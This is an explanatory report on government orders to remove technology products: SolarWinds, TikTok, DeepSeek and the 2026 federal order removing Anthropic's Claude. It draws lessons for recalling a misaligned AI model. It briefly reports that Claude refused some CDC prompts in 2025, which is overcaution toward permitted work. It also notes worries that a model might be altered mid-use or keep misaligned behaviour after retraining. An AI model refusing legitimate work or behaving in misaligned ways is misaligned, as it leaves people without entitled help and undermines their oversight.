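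GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) examined the federal response using incident reports from 24 major agencies. Only nine of the agencies could confidently say whether the intruders had been active on their networks, according to SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*. These were not necessarily the nine agencies that CISA had confirmed as compromised. Six agencies said they did not collect and keep enough data to work out what had happened.

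Many of the records had probably never existed or were already gone. *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2022) summarizes the audit as finding that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none. On the day of the directive, 180 days of logs would have reached back only to mid-June 2020, about nine months after the earliest date Wales gave for the campaign. The count of nine compromised agencies should therefore be treated as a minimum.

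When GAO published its audit, 396 days after the directive, CISA and some affected agencies were still working on their response. Agencies had already finished responding to a separate attack on Microsoft's email servers, which came to light in March 2021. GAO wrote that CISA's efforts had given "a degree of confidence" that the intruders were gone, but that the intruders might still have undiscovered access.

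CISA kept the directive in force for about five years. On 12 January 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives* (Smith, 2026) reported that CISA had closed it. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports CISA's explanation that the order had achieved its objectives and its requirements no longer matched the current risk.

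## What did the bans on TikTok and DeepSeek on government devices cover?

Congress banned TikTok from the devices of every executive agency, and the White House budget office gave agencies until 29 March 2023 to remove it. As of June 2026, the United States had no equivalent order against DeepSeek. Congress had banned it from defence and intelligence systems but left civilian agencies to decide for themselves. DeepSeek is also harder to ban because the company both runs an app and gives away the model weights behind it. Several of the bans cover only the app, so an agency could comply with them and still run a DeepSeek model.

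### Thirty days to remove TikTok

The No TikTok on Government Devices Act became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. Congress left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director, Shalanda Young, issued them on 27 February 2023, the last of the 60 days Congress had allowed. Young's *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* (2023) gave agencies 30 days to find TikTok, delete it from devices they owned or operated, and block internet traffic to it. The block was needed because people can also watch TikTok in a browser.

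By 28 May (day 90), agencies had to rewrite or stop using any contract that might call for TikTok. By 27 June (day 120), they had to add the ban to contract extensions and new solicitations (the documents that invite companies to bid).

This was much faster than the Kaspersky directive, which set a 90-day wait before removal. Young did not ask for removal plans, and agencies had to find and remove the app within the same month. Few officials needed TikTok for their work, and nobody had to find a replacement before deleting it. Kim (2023) reported that some agencies, including the Defense Department, already restricted the app. An agency whose mission kept it from meeting the deadline had to tell the Federal Chief Information Officer in advance, but the memo did not set a later deadline.

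Agency heads or their delegates could grant exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Young told them to do so only where TikTok was critical to the mission and no alternative would work. Each exception had to be for a specific programme or operation, not a whole agency, and could last up to a year. The agency also had to explain in writing how it would limit the risk.

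The memo relied on self-reported compliance. Each agency's chief information officer had to sign a notice by day 90 saying that the work on devices was complete, and agencies had to report how many exceptions they had by day 120. Intelligence activities did not have to report. The budget office could ask to see the paperwork for any other exception, but the memo did not assign anyone to inspect the devices.

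### Contractors' phones

The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA extended the TikTok ban to contractors on 2 June 2023 through a procurement rule. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04; Introduction* (2023), the rule covered any device a contractor used to carry out a federal contract, including devices owned by employees. Employees could keep TikTok on personal phones that they did not use for the contract. Officials had until 3 July to add the new clause to open solicitations and to existing contracts under which they would place future orders.

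The rule applied to purchases of every size, and more than 116,000 companies and other organisations had won federal contracts in the previous fiscal year. But it required less of each contractor than the Kaspersky rule had. Contractors did not have to examine their supply chains for TikTok or report anything they found. According to the Federal Register notice, they could use tools they already had to block websites and remove apps.

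That was a sensible shortcut for TikTok because people install the app or visit the website, and a contractor can usually see both on its own network. It would not work for an AI model built into a supplier's software, because the contractor might have to ask the supplier whether there was anything to remove.

### What inspectors found at the tax agency

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), checked how well the IRS had carried out the ban. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023) found that most of the IRS had blocked TikTok early. Managers said they had always blocked it on computers, and in October 2022, two months before the Act, they blocked it on 6,300 mobile devices. On 1 June 2023, inspectors tested devices at offices in Kentucky, Maryland and Texas and confirmed that the blocks worked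 outside the Criminal Investigation division.

The inspectors also found several groups of devices that the blocks had missed.

| Group | Number | What TIGTA found | The IRS's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones that communications staff used to monitor social media | 23 | Could open TikTok's website and download the app | Blocked access in August 2023 |
| Criminal Investigation's mobile devices | More than 2,800 | Could open the website | Refused to block them all; planned a process for exceptions |
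| Criminal Investigation employees with certain third-party software on their computers | About 900 | Could reach TikTok through the software | Agreed to ask whether this was allowed |
| People using their own devices for IRS work | About 770 | Had not been told that the ban applied to them | Agreed to consult the budget office by October 2024 |

The TikTok block had not covered phones in the IRS's Criminal Investigation division because the division managed them separately, using a different company's software from the rest of the IRS. If the 6,300 blocked devices did not include the division's, about three in ten IRS mobile devices could still open TikTok.

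TIGTA warned the division on 13 April 2023, and a month later the division's chief ordered staff to find and remove the app. By August, five months after the deadline, the division had neither blocked the website nor asked for an exception. Its officials told TIGTA that they didn't need TikTok on their phones because investigators had another way to view it.

The division also argued that it needed no exception for the 900 employees with third-party software, because the software did not connect IRS devices directly to TikTok. Young's memo did not settle that point. An agency could make the same argument about using a banned AI model through another company's service.

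The 23 phones belonging to communications staff show how easily an inventory can miss devices. The IRS called them "unmanaged" because they never connected to its network, so it had not applied its usual controls to them. When TIGTA raised the problem, managers first had each user confirm in writing that TikTok was not on the phone. About three months after the warning, they added the phones to the software that blocks the app.

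The IRS held that the ban did not apply to personal devices, and that the agency could not control what people did on their own phones without violating their constitutional rights. The budget office, which IRS managers had not asked, told TIGTA that the ban covered any device used for an agency's work.

TIGTA also tested 26 other ByteDance-linked sites and apps that the Treasury had told the IRS to block. IRS computers blocked 25 of them, but IRS mobile devices blocked only five. The IRS began fixing the gaps as soon as inspectors pointed them out.

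These figures count devices that could reach TikTok, and TIGTA did not say how many people had used it. They come from a single agency that had started early. Still, Criminal Investigation's phones could open TikTok on 28 May 2023, the deadline for chief information officers to certify that the work was complete, so an accurate notice from the Treasury would have had to mention those phones.

### Missing contract clauses

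The IRS did worse with its contracts. TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2024) examined 216 contract actions signed between 2 June and 16 August 2023 and found that 118 of them, or 55%, lacked the required clause. Officials left it out of 68 of 163 contracts and solicitations, and out of 50 of 53 contract extensions.

The procurement office accepted that 98 of the 118 contracts should have had the clause, and blamed timing for some omissions and oversights for others. It disputed the remaining 20 because their industry codes were not on a Treasury list of contracts that might involve TikTok, although the Treasury had said the list was incomplete. Contracts worth more than $10 million went through a second review, but TIGTA found four for which both reviews had missed the omission.

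The IRS procurement office had searched for existing contracts that might involve TikTok and found none, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found seven. Under one of them, for recruitment, the contractor was to support the IRS's presence on "the full range of social media networks".

A missing clause means that the IRS had not put the TikTok ban in that contract, which would make the ban harder to enforce, but it doesn't mean that the contractor was using TikTok. Missing clauses would matter more with an AI model, since an agency may depend on its contractors to say where the model is.

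The IRS also wanted to use TikTok to warn people about tax scams. It needed an exception from the Treasury, and the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told Bloomberg Law that the process "has not yet been resolved".

### The TikTok ban after a change of owner

The White House opened its own TikTok account in 2025, and TikTok's US business has since changed hands. Neither event repealed the Act. As Young quotes it, the Act covers "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor developed or provided by ByteDance or an entity ByteDance owns. The reference to ByteDance is most naturally read as limiting only which successors are covered, so TikTok itself would remain banned whoever owned it.

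The new owners could argue that the mention of ByteDance applies to TikTok too. They would then have to show that neither ByteDance nor any company it owns still develops or provides the service. The definition sets no minimum stake for owning a company. An agency that reinstalled TikTok because of the sale would be taking a legal risk.

The White House's TikTok account is hard to fit within the exceptions, since none of them covers publicity. The account may still be lawful, because the Act applies to "executive agencies" and it is debatable whether the president's own staff belong to one. But officials may find it harder to persuade employees that TikTok is dangerous while the White House is posting on it.

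### No government-wide order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones and cost less to run. The Navy and NASA soon told their staff not to use DeepSeek, and bureaus of the Commerce Department followed in March. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state devices. Each order covered only the issuer's own staff and systems, so there was no common deadline.

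The closest thing to a government-wide ban on DeepSeek was a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, introduced it on 7 February 2025 with 17 co-sponsors from both parties. Its terms closely followed the TikTok law and would give the budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The House sent the bill to committee the same day it was introduced, and CongressDocket's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* showed no further action by June 2026.

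Other lawmakers proposed broader bans. The Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act would ban downloading or using Chinese apps on federal devices, with exceptions for research and intelligence work. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require the council that Congress created in 2018 to keep a list of AI products from adversary countries. Agencies could use the listed products only in narrow cases such as research.

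Agencies already had a way to ask for a wider order. Young had told them to send the same council, which can recommend removal orders, any evidence that an app other than TikTok posed a substantial supply-chain risk.

Congress did act on defence and intelligence. The annual defence authorization act became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1532 of the act gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to "require the exclusion and removal" of DeepSeek's AI from the department's systems and devices. The text, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, sets a deadline for the Secretary's order but none for finishing the removal. The two are easy to confuse, as with day 90 of the Kaspersky directive.

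The same section barred defence contractors from using DeepSeek's AI on defence contracts, also within 30 days. It does not specify how thoroughly contractors must search other companies' products for the AI, and it requires no report of any findings.

AGORA's text of section 1532 lets the Secretary waive the ban case by case for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions", and sets no time limit on waivers. The last ground is potentially broad, and it is enough for a waiver by itself. The TikTok memo allowed an exception only if the use fell into a permitted category and a mission depended on the app.

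The enacted text of the section requires removal only of AI from DeepSeek, its parent (the Chinese investment firm High Flyer), and companies linked to High Flyer. For other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the Secretary must only "consider" issuing guidance. Some summaries make the section sound broader. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on AI from all four countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* gives a similar account.

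That wider group includes every AI company based in one of those countries, as well as any on a Pentagon list of firms alleged to assist the Chinese military. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reported that nine lawmakers asked the Pentagon in December 2025 to add DeepSeek and other Chinese technology firms to the list. Listing them would change little under section 1532, because it already bans DeepSeek's AI by name and requires the Secretary to consider guidance on AI companies based in China.

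A separate provision, Section 6604, covers the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days, until 16 February 2026, to write rules for removing "the DeepSeek application" from them, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Here too, the deadline was for issuing the rules, and the section let the Director decide when the application had to be removed.

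### Australia's national direction

On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, banned DeepSeek across almost the whole national government with one order. It required agencies to prevent the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and to remove any they found. The department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the order alongside similar ones against TikTok (April 2023) and Kaspersky (February 2025).

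The direction applied to "non-corporate Commonwealth entities". iTnews explains that these are essentially all federal departments and agencies, but not bodies such as the broadcaster ABC, the broadband company NBN Co and Australia Post. Foster was worried that DeepSeek collected a lot of data and that a foreign government could order the company to hand it over.

Australia allowed fewer exemptions from its DeepSeek ban than from its TikTok ban. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, only agencies with national security or regulatory functions, including law enforcement, could seek an exemption for DeepSeek. Under the TikTok direction, an agency's chief security officer could approve an exemption for any "legitimate business reason".

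State governments issued matching orders. Western Australia told its agencies to remove DeepSeek and report their compliance by 19 February, 15 days after the national direction (WA Government, 2025). The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* required exempt agencies to use DeepSeek on a separate device with no access to official information, and to delete it once they no longer needed it.

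Australia has a national compliance figure for its DeepSeek direction, unlike the United States. The Department of Home Affairs assessed 100 entities for 2024–25, and all reported full compliance with the DeepSeek direction and four others, including the Kaspersky ban, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. The reporting year ended on 30 June 2025, so the entities apparently finished within about five months of the direction, though the figure doesn't show when each one did.

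Each entity assesses itself every year and sends the results to the Department of Home Affairs and its own minister, according to the department's *Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) Assessment Report 2024–25*. Australia's national auditors had already found a "persistent optimism bias" in how agencies rated their own cyber security, according to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*. The department acknowledged the same bias in its assessment, and IDM reported that officials would pilot outside checks of the 2024–25 answers.

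Full compliance is plausible for the app, because blocking a website and deleting a program are routine. But only 79% of the same entities rated their management of technology as effective, and an agency with poor records of its own systems could mistakenly report that it had no DeepSeek products.

Australia has since made it quicker to ban further products. On 22 October 2025 Foster ordered agencies to remove everything on a central "Deny List" by 31 October. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) explains that agencies must also remove or block anything the government adds later. Officials recalling an AI model could use a standing rule like this instead of drafting a new order, although agencies would still have to find the model.

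### Banning an app and banning a model's weights

DeepSeek's app connects users to a model on the company's servers, so an agency can cut off access by deleting the app and blocking those servers, much as the IRS did with TikTok.

Neither step affects a downloaded copy of the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights under permissive licences, so anyone can download, modify and reuse them. Capital Brief noted that this could make a total ban much harder to enforce than a ban on TikTok. A cloud company can run the weights on its own servers, and a software maker can build them into a product with a different name. An official's questions to that product would go to the software maker or its cloud host, not to DeepSeek. The agency's firewall would detect no traffic to DeepSeek, and a search of its devices would not find the app. The agency would have to ask the supplier whether the product contains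 the model, as agencies had to do with Kaspersky code inside other companies' equipment.

Whether this gap matters depends on why a government banned DeepSeek. If it was worried about data reaching China, it can largely solve the problem by running the weights on its own servers. India's finance ministry asked employees not to use the DeepSeek app at about the time the technology minister said India would host the model on local servers to protect privacy (Inc42's *Finance Ministry Asks Employees To Not Use ChatGPT, DeepSeek*). These positions are consistent if the worry is where the data goes.

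The Victorian Government's ban exempted open-source language models that run locally on a government system, provided that "the entire codebase is available for inspection" and the agency has taken suitable precautions. The South Australian Government made a similar exemption.

Inspecting a language model's code gives limited reassurance about how the model will behave. The code is fairly short and mostly describes how to do the arithmetic. The model's behaviour depends largely on its weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and predict every answer the model will produce.

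Some objections to DeepSeek also apply to copies of the model run on a government's own servers. Taiwan banned government departments from using the service partly over security, but it also raised concerns about censorship, according to Insurance Journal. A model trained to avoid certain subjects may still avoid them when it runs on a Taiwanese server. CyberCX, an Australian security company, thought it "almost certain" that the Chinese government could direct and control DeepSeek's models as well as its apps and user data, InnovationAus reported.

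Moving a misaligned model to a government server would protect the data people typed into it, but the model would behave much as before. An order that covered only the developer's app would leave copies on government servers running.

The DeepSeek bans and bills define their target in different ways.

| Text | What it covers | Does it reach downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (a bill) | "The DeepSeek application", or a successor application or service from High Flyer or a company it owns | Probably not |
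| Section 6604, for intelligence agencies | "The DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" | Probably not |
| Section 1532, for the Defense Department and its contractors | "Any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, and any successor | Yes |
| Australia's national direction | DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" | Unclear |
| Victoria's guideline | Anything DeepSeek or a related company supplies "directly or indirectly" | Not if the model runs locally and meets the conditions |

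The wording of Australia's national direction is unclear because a file of weights could count as a "product". HR Career understood the direction to cover the app but not the underlying model. Victoria, which wrote its guideline in response to the direction, evidently thought the question needed an explicit answer.

Section 1532 is the only one of these texts that plainly covers the model wherever it runs. It is also more precise about ownership than the TikTok law, because it covers AI from any company in which High Flyer holds at least a 20% stake.

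The definition in AGORA's text is less precise about modified copies. If an American company downloads DeepSeek's weights, trains them further and sells the result under its own name, a contractor could argue that the American company developed the new model. The Pentagon could answer that DeepSeek did most of the development, or that the new model is a "successor". The definition doesn't settle which is right. An order recalling a misaligned model would need to settle whether it covers modified copies, because further training might not remove the behaviour that led to the recall.

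## What happened when the US government ordered Anthropic's Claude removed?

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of President Trump's order of 27 February 2026, and most of the recorded cutoffs came within about a week. The Pentagon took about seven months. It first aimed to finish by 27 August, then moved its deadline twice, and news that it had stopped using Anthropic's products came on 5 October. Removal was harder there because Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military was using it in a war with Iran.

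### Each side's case

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for AI models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

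The Pentagon held that the country's leaders, not a supplier, decide how the military uses a lawful tool. It said in a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the Pentagon also argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses Anthropic was worried about.

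Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave the court more specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In a memo of 2 March 2026, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. The government later argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with the next version of the model before delivering it.

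Anthropic made a technical argument and a moral one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said, in remarks Fortune reported, that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation Michael had mentioned, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

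The two sides also disagreed about a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Government lawyers cited the incident repeatedly. Anthropic replied that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that the company had worked promptly to fix the problem.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

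### The order

President Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". He did not say which other agencies qualified. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* described the six months as applying to the government generally, but most civilian agencies acted as though they had no phase-out period.

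A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He said no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", which, read literally, would have stopped a defence contractor from using Claude to run its payroll. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

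Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and the President threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the government was calling it a security risk while insisting that it keep supplying the product. The Pentagon would presumably answer that an abrupt stop also carried risks. Officials recalling a misaligned model might face the same trade-off, with more reason to fear what the model would do while it stayed in use.

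### The first week at civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, acted on the day of the order. It ran USAi, a service that offered AI models to other agencies, so it could withdraw Claude from all of them with one decision. It also removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue agencies use to buy software at agreed prices.

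| Agency | What it did | When |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Told agencies that USAi was suspending all Anthropic models | 27 February (day 0) |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and drop it as a subcontractor | Within days of the order |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude, and told staff to look for alternatives | By 2 March (day 3) |
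| Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use; the models were then gone from its systems | 2 March (day 3); by the end of that week |

Other agencies moved at a similar pace. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise Claude on 28 February, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. DHS leaders ordered firewall blocks. The Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work with Anthropic's AI.

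For some agencies, removing Claude was a small job. The State Department's consular bureau had placed an $18,960 order with Anthropic in February, according to Washington Technology. Staff at Health and Human Services already had access to ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini. An agency in that position could turn Claude off before working out everything it used Claude for.

The dates in the table are for blocking access and cancelling contracts. Treasury is the only one of the four agencies where the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites a record that the models were no longer available. The court also treated the steps taken by Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission as interim, because it had too little evidence that those agencies had made a final decision.

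Turning off an agency's own chatbot also doesn't remove Claude from contractors' services. One of Anthropic's partners had been using Claude for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, part of Health and Human Services, and had to switch to a competing model. The contractor made that change, so an official who tested only the department's own Claude accounts would have missed it.

### Whether civilian agencies went back

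Agencies were free to resume using Claude from 26 March, day 27, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred them from carrying out the President's order while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* restored the situation that existed before the President's order but did not require anyone to use Claude, so an agency that had turned it off could leave it off for its own reasons.

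NASA came closest to a documented return to Anthropic's products. It had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services around the time of the order. In April, according to news reports Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model offered for cyber defence. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules that would let other agencies use Mythos too. NASA may not have restored its earlier access, but it was using an Anthropic product within about two months of an order to stop using all of them.

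Lin's ruling of 27 August mentions no similar return at Treasury, State, Health and Human Services or GSA. Government lawyers argued that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and Lin attributed that to her injunction. Some contracts evidently survived, then, but that doesn't show that anyone was using the model.

### The Pentagon's moving deadline

Hegseth's six-month period would have ended on 27 August. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, then gave the department 180 days in a memo dated 6 March, which moved the deadline to 2 September. (The California court dates this memo to 5 March.) On 2 April she restarted the 180 days in a second memo.

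| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | The President orders removal, with six months for the Pentagon |
| 6 March | 7 | Davies's first memo sets a deadline of 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | Her second memo sets a deadline of 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force Research Laboratory sends contractors a formal notice |
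| 1 August | 155 | The laboratory's contractors must report where they use Anthropic's products |
| 27 August | 181 | The original six months end |
| 1 September | 186 | The laboratory's contractors must have removed the products |
| 2 September | 187 | The first memo's deadline passes |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says "about 90%" has moved to other models |
| 29 September | 214 | The second memo's deadline |
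| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Breaking Defense compared the two memos and found them almost identical, except that Davies had dropped the claim that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It did not report why, but the most likely reason is the injunction Lin had issued a week earlier. Lin had blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of Anthropic but had left it free to change AI suppliers, so Davies could still order the same removal if she left the designation out. If so, the 27 extra days may have resulted from redoing the paperwork.

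Passing the order down the hierarchy took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force took 49 days from the April memo to issue its own order, less than a page long. Its research laboratory took another 49 days to send contractors a formal notice. The laboratory wanted removal finished by 1 September, four weeks before the department's deadline, to leave time for administrative processing. A contractor that first heard of the requirement on 9 July therefore had 23 days to search its systems and 54 days to clear them, though the laboratory had told at least some contractors earlier.

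In the Kaspersky case, DHS gave every agency deadlines on the first day for searching for the software, planning its removal and starting to remove it. Davies set an end date for removing Claude, and at least in the Air Force, each level below her then worked out its own intermediate steps.

### What "about 90%" meant, and when Maven moved

Michael gave the best-known progress figure on 10 September, when he told reporters, "I'd say about 90% has transitioned" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Vincent understood him to mean the military's classified systems. Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If nine small tools had moved and one heavily used tool had not, 90% of the tools would have moved, but most of the use might not have. Michael was also a party to the dispute, and his department was waiting for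 a ruling from the D.C. Circuit.

He was more definite about Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence and pick targets. He said all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

Earlier reports suggested that moving Maven off Claude would be slow. Reuters reported on 19 March that many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of its sources said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran war.

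Michael's account can still be right. If Stanley's work began in mid-April and included Maven, Palantir could have finished by early summer, which Michael could fairly have called "months ago" in September. The Marine Corps had less to remove. On 20 March, the colonel who directs its Project Dynamis said the service would not be using Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Different parts of the military could therefore have stopped using Claude at different times while using the same platform.

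"Moved" is also ambiguous for a system like Maven. Palantir could have switched most users to another model while some older workflows still sent requests to Claude. An official could reasonably say that system had moved, though an analyst who relied on one of those workflows would say it still used Claude. A dated log of requests to Claude would show whether Maven still used it, but Michael did not offer one.

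The final date is uncertain too. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon may have stopped some days earlier, possibly by its 29 September deadline. 정 says the removal was delayed by about two months because Claude was built into several systems. The delay was 39 days if measured from 27 August to the day of the report.

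### Why the Pentagon needed seven months

Replacing the model itself was easy, but disconnecting Claude from everything people had built around it was slow. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, explained that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain places. Staff had to disconnect it from each of those places separately.

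A replacement also needed security approval before anyone could use it on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said recertification could take months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Saunders's estimate can't have held for every system, because the Pentagon finished in 220 days. The Pentagon may have sped up approvals or put new models into systems it had already approved. OpenAI gave it a head start by announcing a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Still, adding models took time even on GenAI.mil, which handles unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added there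 only on 31 August, four days after the original target date for removing Claude.

The Pentagon had made the problem worse by relying on a single model. Michael called this a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any one model might fall behind its competitors. If the department had approved a second model for classified work, it could have moved people to it while looking for a permanent replacement. Health and Human Services had roughly this option with its chatbots.

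The war made it dangerous to stop using Claude suddenly. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that its main task was to sort through and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that had once taken days of analysis. Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat.

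Some staff did not want to give Claude up. Reuters found people "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Software developers stood to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said staff were sometimes doing work by hand in Microsoft Excel that Claude used to do.

Others expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the two sides would settle within six months. That hope had some basis, since Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, that "we are very close here". But by about 5 March Michael was saying publicly that talks were dead. Officials would have less reason to expect a reversal if a model had behaved dangerously, though a developer might promise a fix and some users would probably wait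 for it.

People also had to learn a new model's faults. Someone who has used Claude for months knows which of its answers to double-check, but another model will make different mistakes. In Scientific American, Kahn worried about "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in the change. Staff might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's.

Opinions differed on how much the military lost. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster. Vincent also spoke to an official who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where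 users could not build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model was better.

### Exemptions and contractors' certificates

Davies's March memo allowed exemptions, but only she could grant them. Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, reported that she would do so only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". The work had to be mission-critical and directly support national security operations, with no viable alternative, and the unit requesting the exemption had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. These rules were stricter than those of the TikTok ban, which let each agency head or a delegate approve exceptions.

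The same memo told officials to prioritise removing Claude from critical systems, including those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. Operators of these systems were also among those who could most easily argue that their work was mission-critical, so a missile-defence unit with no approved replacement could have been among the first required to remove Claude despite having one of the strongest cases for keeping it.

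Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". If Davies granted many, the Pentagon could have announced that it had finished removing Claude while some units were still using it with permission. Vincent reported Michael's 90% figure without a count of exemptions.

Contractors faced a separate process. Davies gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to certify full compliance by the end of the 180-day period. If her April memo kept the 30-day deadline, notices were due by 2 May, more than two months before the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its formal notice.

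A contractor had to know where it used Claude before it could certify anything. The laboratory asked about all "products or services provided by Anthropic" and its affiliates, and contractors answered through an online form. Breaking Defense noted that even taking inventory could be complicated if Claude was embedded in other products. A contractor might have to ask its supplier, which might have to ask its own supplier.

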